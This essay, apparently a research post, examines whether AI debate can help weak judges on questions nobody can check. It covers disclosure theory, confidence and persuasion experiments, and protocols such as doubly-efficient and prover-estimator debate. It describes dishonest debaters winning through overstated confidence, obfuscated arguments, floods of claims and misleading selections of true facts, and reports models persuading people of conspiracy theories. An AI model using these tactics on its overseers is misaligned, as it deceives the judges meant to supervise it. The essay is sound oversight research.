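In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts consider parties who supply verifiable information of this kind. Sometimes one party is enough. Suppose a seller has an inspector's certificate that grades a mill from 1 to 10, with every grade equally likely, and can show it or withhold it. If buyers treat a missing certificate as an average grade of 5.5, sellers with a 6 or better will show theirs. Buyers who realise this will assume that the remaining grades average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 will show theirs too. This continues until every seller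 with a grade above 1 has a reason to show the certificate. Buyers therefore learn every grade, provided they know that the certificate exists, know what the seller wants and can follow the reasoning. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary for a decision maker like this, but that it is not generally sufficient for one who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

A debate judge is likely to be the second kind of decision maker, but the result still holds if the parties have opposed interests. Gentzkow and Kamenica, both economists, write that the parties reveal everything if in each possible state of the world one of them wants that state to be known. A debate over a yes-or-no question meets this condition because, whichever answer is true, one debater benefits from proving it. If Hale's letter lay in an archive and an archivist certified extracts, the judge could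 believe whatever either side proved without knowing anything about mills, sellers or strategy. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that two opposed debaters can help a weak judge more than one adviser can.

Proving a whole answer is often impossible, though. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi model parties who know the facts and have conflicting aims, but can each prove only part of what they know. If the letter has twelve lines and the archivist will certify just one, no single line proves what the whole letter says. But Alice can recite all twelve lines and Bob can choose which one to certify. If she has altered anything, he can expose her by picking an altered line. If her recital is accurate, no line he picks can contradict it. The judge can therefore believe Alice unless Bob refutes her, without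 knowing much about what either of them wants. Lipman and Seppi show that surprisingly little proof can be enough when interests conflict, as long as some available piece of evidence would expose each false claim. This is very close to Irving and colleagues' hypothesis, and it explains why the liar is at a disadvantage, since a single certified line is enough to expose a lie anywhere in the letter.

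Sometimes neither side produces any proof, and the judge has to decide what that implies. Barnes and colleagues had found a similar decision awkward in their own rules. When a debate ended with no contested objections, they told judges to assume that the remaining claims had no obvious good objections. They were fairly sure this was wrong, because what a lack of objections implies depends on how debaters decide when to object.

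Hyun Song Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) analyses a simpler form of this problem. It compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Each party may obtain proof, which it can hide but not fake. Suppose Alice has an 80% chance of obtaining a certified copy if the letter called off the sale, Bob has a 40% chance if it did not, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. If nobody produces a copy, that is evidence against Alice, because she was more likely to find one if she was right than Bob was if he was right. A judge who then rules against her is right 80% of the time when the letter called off the sale and always right when it did not, for an average of 90%. An arbitrator who investigates alone with a 60% chance of finding proof, the average of the two parties' chances, and guesses otherwise is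 right 80% of the time. Shin finds more generally that the adversarial procedure can do better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on the party better able to meet it. The judge needs a reasonable idea of how likely each side was to find proof, since a judge who put the burden on Bob in this example would be right only 70% of the time.

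In these models the parties get evidence without having to search for it. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole ask who will do the searching. They suppose that an organisation has to choose between two causes and keeps the status quo if it finds evidence for neither or for both. It can pay investigators only according to the decision it reaches. Someone who investigates both causes and has already found evidence for one has good reason to stop, since evidence for the other would cancel it and leave the status quo in place. Two advocates, each paid when their own cause prevails, both have a reason to keep looking. Here too the parties cannot invent evidence. The result supports having two debaters when someone has to search archives for the answer, although advocates may also have reasons to hide what they find.

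None of these results applies once the letter is burned and nobody has a copy. Milgrom and Roberts's result requires a debater who can prove the true state, and now no debater can. Bob can say that Alice got line four wrong, but no archivist can certify the line. The judge can infer nothing from a debater's silence about certified copies, because nobody could have obtained one, and an advocate who searches for them will find none. Restoring the ledger helps only in part, because the archivist can certify the loan entry but not how much weight it deserves.

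If lying put a debater at a disadvantage, that disadvantage could replace hard evidence. But this assumption is the refutation hypothesis again, and the disclosure theorems cannot support it. For debates of pure assertion, the optimists' case depends on how often capable liars slip up, which only experiments can show.

### Irving and Yudkowsky in 2026

Irving has remained hopeful about alignment while becoming more guarded about debate. In August 2026, he argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky suggested that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight, the family of methods, including debate, for supervising systems stronger than their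 supervisors.

Irving is optimistic about debate without assuming that truth wins every time two strong opponents meet. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, he said that the honest side can lose by default when neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument, and that nobody has a good solution. The liar only has to tell the judge that an opponent who knew of a flaw could point to it. The same retort works in the burned letter case for a different reason. Alice knows exactly which of Bob's sentences is false, but she cannot prove it to anyone.

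He also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from experiments with current models. He said their accuracy decays as they argue back and forth with an opponent, and the exchange breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. On that view, a disappointing experiment with today's debaters doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the debate breaks down before much of the long questioning that is supposed to wear a liar down. The same limitation leaves optimists with little direct evidence about debates between highly skilled opponents.

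Irving said that a Go program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that exploit that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. He expects something similar whenever training optimises for long enough against a fixed measure of success. In debate training, that measure is the judge's verdict. Testing even some of the claims lets a judge catch some of the tricks, but a judge who cannot test any has to reward whatever sounds most like an honest account.

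## The case that uncheckable debates reward confidence over honesty

By the equal-value proof, a judge who starts with even odds and has only the debaters' word will be right 50% of the time. The proof assumes that both debaters play as well as they can. An honest debater may not, because it says what it believes, and when nobody has observed the fact, it often believes only that its answer is probably right. Its opponent can still claim to be certain. If judges find certainty convincing, the honest side will lose more often than it wins, and the judge will do worse than chance.

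### Seventy percent against ninety-nine

Take the version of Hale's letter in which neither debater has read it and both work from the diary and the ledger. The letter did in fact call off the sale. Alice weighs the traces, concludes that there is a 70% chance that it did, and tells the judge so. Bob says he is 99% sure that it did not, which leaves 1% for the true answer. The judge cannot tell whose reasoning is better and averages the two figures:

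(0.70 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.355.

The judge assigns the true answer a probability of 35.5% and rules for Bob. Averaging the log odds, another common way to combine forecasts, lowers that probability to about 13%. With either method, Alice can tie with Bob only by claiming 99% herself.

Honest debaters are sometimes wrong, so one case proves little. If Alice is well calibrated, meaning that her stated confidence matches how often she is right, her answer will be true in 70 of a hundred disputes like this one. The judge who averages will rule for Bob every time and be right in 30. A judge who always sided with the less certain debater would be right in 70, but only until Bob lowered his stated confidence to 60%, below Alice's.

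Debate training rewards whatever wins, so if saying 99% beats saying 70%, both debaters will learn to say 99%. The judge then can't learn anything from their stated confidence, and accuracy goes back to 50%. The judge also loses Alice's honest 70%, which may have been the best estimate anyone could make from the diary and the ledger.

### What a scoring rule needs

Forecasters have a standard remedy for exaggeration, the quadratic scoring rule. Someone states a probability q that an event happened, and later pays a loss of (1 − q)² if it did and q² if it didn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to lose

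p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecast doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second is zero only when q equals p, so a forecaster minimizes her expected loss by saying what she believes. Alice, who believes 70%, expects to lose 0.21 if she says 70% and about 0.29 if she says 99%. Exaggerating would reduce her loss by 0.09 if she turned out to be right, but would raise it from 0.49 to 0.98 if she turned out to be wrong.

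The rule can't be applied until someone learns whether the event happened, and nobody ever will in the case of Hale's letter. A trainer could use the judge's verdict instead, but a debater would then do best by stating the probability that the judge will side with it. In the example, Bob says 99%, wins, and receives almost no penalty. Alice honestly says 70%, loses the debate, and receives a penalty of 0.49.

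Occasionally learning the truth deters exaggeration less than it deters outright lies. Suppose again that the truth comes out in one case in fifty, and that saying 99% raises a debater's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. The exaggeration adds 0.084 to the expected loss in the cases where the truth comes out. To make exaggeration a losing strategy, the trainer would have to weight the scoring rule about 300 times as heavily as a win.

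How debaters are rewarded also matters, even when the judge eventually learns every outcome. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants to seem well informed. She typically does not want to report truthfully what she observed, even though her audience later sees what happened. For example, an analyst with weak evidence for a surprising result may still think the usual result is more likely, and predict the usual one to protect her reputation. A debater rewarded for seeming well informed has a similar incentive to distort its reports, so trainers can't rely on outcomes and reputation alone to keep it honest.

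### Witnesses and advisers

Psychologists studied whether people reward certainty in witnesses and advisers well before anyone proposed AI debate. People do trust confident witnesses more, but Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it. One of their experiments resembles a debate. According to The Psychologist, participants compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

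In later experiments that also set two witnesses against each other, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have no other information, but stop once they can see how well a witness's confidence matches the facts.

The judge of an uncheckable debate has only the debaters' confidence to go on. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested that condition in *Cheap talk and credibility*. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their guesses. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. Independently of their confidence, some were right about five photographs in a row and others were wrong about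 all five.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each guess. Confidence then made advisers seem more credible when they were right and less credible when they were wrong. On a five-point credibility scale, confident advisers who were wrong scored 2.23, the lowest of any group, while unconfident advisers who were just as wrong scored 2.84.

The second study, with 377 participants, withheld this feedback from one group. That group rated accurate and inaccurate advisers as equally accurate. They moved their guesses 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, and whether the adviser was right made no detectable difference. Another group could buy feedback. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, so confidence also discouraged people from checking.

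The participants earned lottery tickets under a version of the quadratic scoring rule, which gave them a reason to report their uncertainty honestly. No such rule applied to the advisers, and none applies to debaters who are rewarded for winning the judge's verdict.

The same dependence on feedback appears when the adviser is an AI system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Among people who had learned the right answer after each of the four earlier questions, the model persuaded 67% if it had been right on all four and 21% if it had been wrong on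 all four. Among people who had received no feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48% respectively, a difference small enough to be chance.

Jones and colleagues also looked for an advantage in arguing for the truth, and found none on the questions people knew least about. In people's first conversations, which covered questions they had felt sure about, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 57% when it argued for a false one. This comparison was exploratory, but it fits the idea that judges resist a falsehood by noticing that it conflicts with something they know. A judge deciding what a burned letter said would have very little such knowledge to draw on.

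### AI judges and AI debaters

AI judges may share the preference for certainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested them on answers containing phrases that express certainty or doubt but don't change whether the answer is correct. Most marked such answers down, and more so when the phrase expressed doubt. Those models are now old, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) still lists the penalty on uncertainty among the known biases of AI judges.

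Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) include "assertiveness bias", a preference for confident answers over hedged ones, among the twelve biases in their benchmark in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. Their example contrasts the plain statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with an answer that begins "Undoubtedly" and gets the comparison backwards. They found that current AI judges had significant biases overall, though some were much more susceptible than others. An assertiveness bias would matter most in a debate with no checkable claims, because the judge could not test a confident answer the way it can compare two decimals.

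An AI judge can be misled even when it has access to the facts. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, two AI judges graded the same database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false warning from a supposed expert. That judge deferred to the warning and graded the transfer as a failure.

A debater can only report an honest 70% if it knows that 70% is the right figure. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy motions between ten models. After each speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two estimates should add up to about 100%. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the closing ones. In 62% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were above 75%.

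Models debating copies of themselves also became more confident of winning, rising from 64% to 75%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates started at 50% but still rose to 57%. The debaters had little to gain by bluffing in private, so the inflated figures look like a failure of self-assessment. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they were estimating their chances of winning, not of being right. College debaters in an earlier study also put their chances at 65% on average, so people are not a much better example to follow.

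### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Confidence matters less if listeners can recognise a bad argument. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can in a study of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so a model arguing against a theory was usually right.

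The truth had no consistent advantage. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The truth did have an advantage in large changes of mind. In the first study, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

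In a third study, Costello and colleagues instructed the model to use only accurate arguments. The case for the theories now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the case against lowered it by 11.0, about as much as before. The case for the theories was weaker partly because, in about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it kept 64% of its earlier effect by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. An opponent looking for false statements to refute would find few in such a case. The liars in Barnes and colleagues' physics debates got away with a misleading framework in the same way.

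The accuracy instruction is only partly encouraging for debate. It worked because the model had a fair idea of which claims about these well-known theories were true. For a fact nobody has observed, the model may have no accurate account to draw on. The model also had no reward for ignoring the instruction, as a debater trained to win would. Even without such training, models differ a good deal. When Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote and lowered belief by 14 points. The other three raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

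Each participant heard only one side, so these studies were not debates. The closest thing to an opponent's reply came at the end of the first study, when another copy of the model told participants they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This shows that rebuttal can undo persuasion when people know which speaker misled them and that speaker cannot reply, but a debate judge has neither advantage.

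### The quantity of information

A debater can also seem to have the better case just by saying more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations, mostly about British policy. The humans included laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. In the first study, they moved opinion 6.0 percentage points further than the elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

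The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap closed completely when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and in messages of human length. Because they assigned people to the slow or the fast AI at random, this is good evidence that speed and length caused the advantage. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the study's groups and models, those that made more claims persuaded more. The researchers think the number of claims probably explains the advantage, but this evidence is correlational because they did not vary the number separately.

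Confident wording did not explain the AI's persuasiveness. The AI used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than people did, which counts against a simple version of the argument, that the debater who sounds surest always wins. But this finding does little to help the honest side, because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

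An honest AI debater may run out of material before a dishonest one, even if both write equally fast and a word limit keeps them from flooding the judge. If Alice read a short letter before Orme burned it, she can report only the details it contained, while Bob can keep inventing details as long as they are consistent with one another. Within any word limit, he can also choose details that sound more precise than hers. Zhou and colleagues list a preference for specific details and numbers as another bias of AI judges.

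Judges in a debate know that both speakers want to win. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to persuade them. But judges know this about both debaters, so it gives them reason to doubt both without helping them identify the honest one. Most of the chatbot's claims in that study were accurate, so people who knew its aim also discounted a good deal of true information.

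### Asking for odds and checking records

A sensible judge would not just average the debaters' probabilities. Irving and colleagues wanted opponents to attack overstated confidence, and in prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, one debater assigns probabilities to the other's claims. For Hale's letter, the judge could ask each debater for the evidence behind their figure. If the starting odds are 1 to 3 that the letter called off the sale, Alice's 70% that it did requires evidence 7 times as probable if it did as if it didn't. Bob's 99% that it didn't requires evidence 33 times as probable if it didn't as if it did. If the only evidence is a cancelled loan that slightly favours Alice, Bob has nothing to support his figure.

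This is a good reply for circumstantial evidence if the judge can follow the odds and has some way to assess the ratios, which Bob will also dispute. It helps little when the debaters claim to have read the letter, since someone who had read it could reasonably be 99% sure. Putting the numbers in the open also doesn't seem to restrain current models' confidence. When Prasad and Nguyen showed both debaters each other's stated chances of winning, the average still rose from 64% to 74%.

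The witness experiments suggest another remedy. The confident witness lost credibility over a mistake unrelated to the accident, so a judge may be able to learn about a speaker from side matters that someone can check. Suppose records of earlier debates show that Bob's answers are right 55% of the time when he says 99%, and that Alice's are right 70% of the time when she says 70%. The judge can read Bob's 99% as 55%, which leaves 45% for Alice's answer, the true one. Averaging that with Alice's own 70% gives 57.5%, so the judge now rules for Alice.

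This correction assumes that Bob exaggerates no more when nobody can check him than when somebody can. But a debater that can distinguish the two cases has a strong incentive to exaggerate only on uncheckable questions, where a good record on the checkable ones could make it more persuasive. In 67% of cases, Jones and colleagues' model talked people out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of, largely because it had been right four times before.

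### Letting debaters choose their side

If experimenters assign the sides, they force one debater to argue for something it may not believe. If the debaters choose, as in the 2018 design, and both think the letter probably called off the sale, they can both say so, and the judge never hears the 99% case for the other side. But as long as the reward depends on winning, a debater does best by choosing the answer the judge will most readily accept, whether or not the debater believes it.

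Sincerity can also make a wrong answer harder to spot. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned answers to human persuaders, who therefore argued against their own view about half the time. When they did, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for what they believed, the figures were 56% and 43%. This was another exploratory comparison on a small sample, but the direction makes sense, because someone who believes a falsehood has reasons for it and can present them without pretending. When nobody has observed the fact, both debaters may be sincere, in which case a judge who listens for signs of lying won't find any.

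*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which a pair of AI models disagreed and exactly one was right. Each model defended its own answer before a much weaker AI judge. Averaged over the different tests, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about what it would have scored by flipping a coin between the two answers. It was right 57.0% of the time when it read a separate argument from each model and the two did not interact. The judge scored only 19.6% alone, so it did need the models' answers, but letting the models debate made it worse at choosing between them.

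### Disagreement resolution

Jiang and colleagues propose removing the contest altogether. In their protocol, disagreement resolution, the two models act as advisers who share the aim of finding the right answer:

1. Each adviser gives its answer and an argument for it.
2. After reading the other's argument, each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement turns.
3. Each decides how likely its answer is to be right, then keeps it or adopts the other's.
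4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and the judge gives a final answer.

The judge was right 62.1% of the time on average, 12.9 percentage points more than with debate. The gain ranged from 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers to 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, debate did about 3 points better.

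The 62.1% reflects the advisers more than the judge, because the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge then accepted their answer almost every time. The better adviser in each pair, working alone, was right 64.6% of the time on the same questions. A judge who knew which adviser was better could therefore have done slightly better by skipping the discussion and accepting that adviser's answer.

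The advisers' stated confidence would have been a poor guide to which of them was right. They rated it high, medium or low, and Jiang and colleagues converted these ratings to 75%, 50% and 25% before applying the quadratic scoring rule. GLM-4.6's average penalty was about 0.07 when its final answer was right and about 0.54 when it was wrong. A model that always reported high confidence would have penalties of 0.06 and 0.56. GLM-4.6 therefore expressed nearly as much confidence when it was wrong as when it was right, even without an opponent to beat.

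An expert can work out the answers to these questions, so the advisers could often find a flaw by rechecking the reasoning. Two advisers with the same diary and ledger could likewise check their reasoning about Hale's letter for a mistake in a likelihood ratio, and might agree on 60% instead of arguing over a verdict. If neither can examine the point their disagreement depends on, each can judge the other's claim only by the other's confidence.

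Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and say that a dishonest one would make their protocol about as vulnerable as debate. The protocol could do even worse than debate when an honest adviser is 70% sure of the true answer and a dishonest one claims to be 99% sure of the opposite. If the honest adviser takes the other for an honest equal, it has good reason to give way, and the judge would then hear both advisers agree on the false answer.

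## What the formal guarantees say when the final judge can only guess

Most of the debates described so far had loose rules, and a designer might hope to fix their faults with stricter ones. Theorists have proved that under certain rules the honest side wins more often than not, however skilful its opponent. In these proofs, an oracle answers the last disputed question. In the case of Hale's letter, that oracle may be a person who is guessing.

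### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. To defend a true answer, an honest debater might have to work through exponentially many steps, which no real system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this requirement. In its protocols, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take and still has the advantage over a liar with unlimited computing power. The verifier, a simple procedure that applies the rules and consults the oracle, examines only one step of the argument.

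The debaters follow a plan written in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so the oracle answers that question. People disagree about such things, so the oracle is random. Each time anyone asks it a given question, it answers "yes" with the same probability, independently of its earlier answers.

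Alice claims that the plan leads to "yes", and Bob disputes this. They go through the plan one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the oracle would answer "yes" at this step, given the answers so far.
2. Alice and Bob each obtain a random number from a fresh copy of the other. The two numbers together decide whether the step counts as "yes", at the odds Alice stated, and neither debater can bias the draw alone.
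3. Bob lets the step stand or objects. If he lets it stand, they move on.
4. If he objects, the debate ends there. The verifier puts that one question to the oracle many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two are close, and Bob wins if they are not.
5. If Bob never objects, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

Suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in a study, and Bob objects. The verifier sends the study to a group of raters. If about 75% of them find one, Alice wins.

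The theorem compares the debate's outcome with the answer someone would get by carrying out the whole plan and consulting the oracle at every step. If that answer would be "yes" at least two thirds of the time, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of debates against any opponent. If it would be "yes" at most one third of the time, an honest Bob limits Alice to winning at most 40% of debates.

The plan must also not be too sensitive to small errors. If changing each of the oracle's probabilities by at most some amount changes the final probability by at most K times that amount, the number of questions the verifier asks grows with K² but not with the length of the plan. That number is still far from practical. With the constants in the published proof, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers on the disputed step, because the verifier must detect differences of about one part in 600.

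### What the theorem counts as correct

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce their work with the example of an AI system that drafts a long contract, for which "correctness is defined by human judgement". This is reasonable for contracts, since whether a clause binds the buyer ultimately depends on how a court would read it. The same definition doesn't fit the question of what Hale wrote on 3 May, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgement now.

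Suppose the plan's last step is to decide whether, given the diary and the ledger, the letter called off the sale. Alice has read the letter and knows that it did, but only 30% of judges would say so. If she puts the probability at 99%, Bob objects, the verifier polls the judges, and Alice loses. In the theorem's sense, the honest answer is 30%. The debate will then usually return "no", which is false but matches what most judges believe. The theorem guarantees that the debate faithfully reports the oracle's opinion, so the result is guaranteed to be true only as far as that opinion is.

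A faithful report of the judges' opinion can be useful. Bob won the debates about confidence by saying 99%, whereas here a debater who misstates what the judges think loses as soon as the opponent objects. But the theorem assumes that the oracle's answer probabilities don't depend on what the debaters have said. Real judges usually read the arguments before they answer, and the proof does not cover how a persuasive falsehood might change their minds.

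The oracle can also be a factual check. If Alice and Bob dispute whether the bank's ledger has an entry for 5 May, someone can open the ledger, and the theorem's guarantee then applies to what the ledger contains. The problem is steps that only opinion can settle. If the judges would give the same answers whatever the letter said, the debate would too, which agrees with the equal-value proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible and that the oracle will probably have flaws in practice. They leave open whether similar theorems hold for an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends the theory to protocols with a single AI system and no opponent, but these protocols also verify computations that consult an oracle.

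Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a human checker can miss the truth. Their theorem limits how often a person will accept a false claim, whatever the AI system says, provided that each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a falsehood. For instance, if a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random exposes the problem at least 2% of the time, and more checks raise the chance. Whoever uses the theorem must supply the minimum chance. If the archivist certifies one random line of the twelve-line letter, the check has a one in twelve chance of exposing a single altered line. Once the letter is burned, if no other trace survives, that chance is zero and the theorem gives no protection.

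### Asking 101 judges

The 60% in the theorem is easy to raise. Run the debate 101 times and take the majority verdict. The random draws are independent by design, so the chance that the majority matches what the full plan would produce is at least

∑ₖ₌₅₁¹⁰¹ C(101, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98.

The same arithmetic applies to the truth only if the judges' errors are independent. In that case, if each judge has a 60% chance of being right about Hale's letter, a majority of 101 judges is also right about 98% of the time. This is the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, and Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) notes its independence assumption in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single judge.

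When nobody has observed the fact, judges will share much of their error. In the earlier example, the cancelled loan made it 57% likely that the letter called off the sale. Suppose 101 judges study the ledger and reason perfectly. They will all answer "yes", and in 43% of cases like this one they will all be wrong. Adding judges can correct for one judge's bad arithmetic or careless reading, but not for a misleading ledger entry.

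A majority vote reduces accuracy if the judges lean slightly towards the wrong answer. For example, most people may assume that a man who has agreed to sell his mill will go through with it, so that each judge has only a 45% chance of being right in the cases where debate is needed. The same procedure that raises accuracy from 60% to 98% would then lower it. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority of 101 judges would be right about 16% of the time.

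Polling more judges therefore helps only if their accuracy is above 50%, and nobody can measure that by marking their answers to an uncheckable question. Corrada-Emmanuel shows how to estimate judges' accuracy without an answer key, from how often they agree over a batch of cases. With three or more judges who err independently, exactly two solutions fit the pattern of agreement. For example, two judges who are each right 60% of the time agree in 52% of cases (0.36 + 0.16), but so do two who are each right 40% of the time. To choose between the solutions, someone must already know that the judges do better than chance. The method also fails if the judges share their errors, because judges who always make the same mistakes agree as often as judges who make none.

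Irving and colleagues expected some threshold of this kind. In the original proposal, they argued that once judges perform well enough, only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice, and they left open whether people perform that well. They added that it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge with confidence. For Hale's letter, that seems more attainable than a correct verdict.

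### Flaws that neither debater can find

So far, the honest debater could always find the step where its opponent went wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano explained why the honest debater often couldn't do this in their team's physics debates. A dishonest debater can build an argument in which both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

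Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A liar who claims that it is prime picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to locate a factor to say which, and some encryption depends on that problem being hard. If the honest debater guesses, the liar splits the chosen range again. After repeated guesses, the debate almost always ends at a small range that contains no factor.

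The honest debater can say that one of the steps is wrong without knowing which, but a liar can say the same about an honest proof. A judge who checks one step will always find it correct in the honest argument and almost always in the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the judge could learn that looking for factors is much harder than checking a proof. But they built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and in those cases they saw no feature that would identify the dishonest argument.

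The liar doesn't need to know much to use this strategy. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, and supports the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the liar either has a true claim to defend or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

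They suspect the problem is serious because people and models know some things by reasoning step by step and others by generalising over many examples. Debate was designed to verify step-by-step reasoning. A debater that has seen the records of ten thousand failed sales may be justifiably 90% sure that Hale's letter called off the sale, yet have no explicit argument that a layperson could check. It would have to construct one for the judge, and it might then be no better than its opponent at finding flaws in an argument so unlike its own reasons.

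Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check by reading all of it, even though the verifier looks at only one step. This rules out the very large, mostly unwritten trees of argument that made the 2018 proposal attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the large trees by changing the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how probable he thinks each subclaim is and how the subclaims depend on one another; he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down. They continue until they reach a claim small enough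 for the oracle.

At the last step, Alice's payoff depends on the gap between the oracle's answer, counted as 1 or 0, and Bob's probability. Suppose Bob gives 90% to claims of a certain sort, the judges reject 40% of them, and Alice always says that he is too high. She gains 0.9 whenever the judges reject the claim and loses 0.1 whenever they accept it:

0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

This is exactly the size of Bob's error, because he said the judges accept 90% of these claims and they actually accept 60%. If his figure had been right on average, she would have gained nothing.

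Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which is enough to undermine the conclusion. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She can't do better without knowing something that Bob doesn't, so Bob defeats the argument without finding the flaw.

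The protocol must also protect an honest Alice from a Bob who gives unfairly low estimates. In each round, it compares Bob's new estimates with his previous one and rewards Alice if she predicts the direction of any inconsistency. A false estimate will therefore either contradict a later one or remain until it is checked against the oracle. Payoffs grow each round, so Alice gains more by catching Bob than she lost earlier.

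This works only if small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Suppose every subclaim starts with the right answer, and each answer then has a probability of at most ε of changing. The argument is ρ-stable if, however the changes are correlated, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the earlier definition that had undermined the main theorem.

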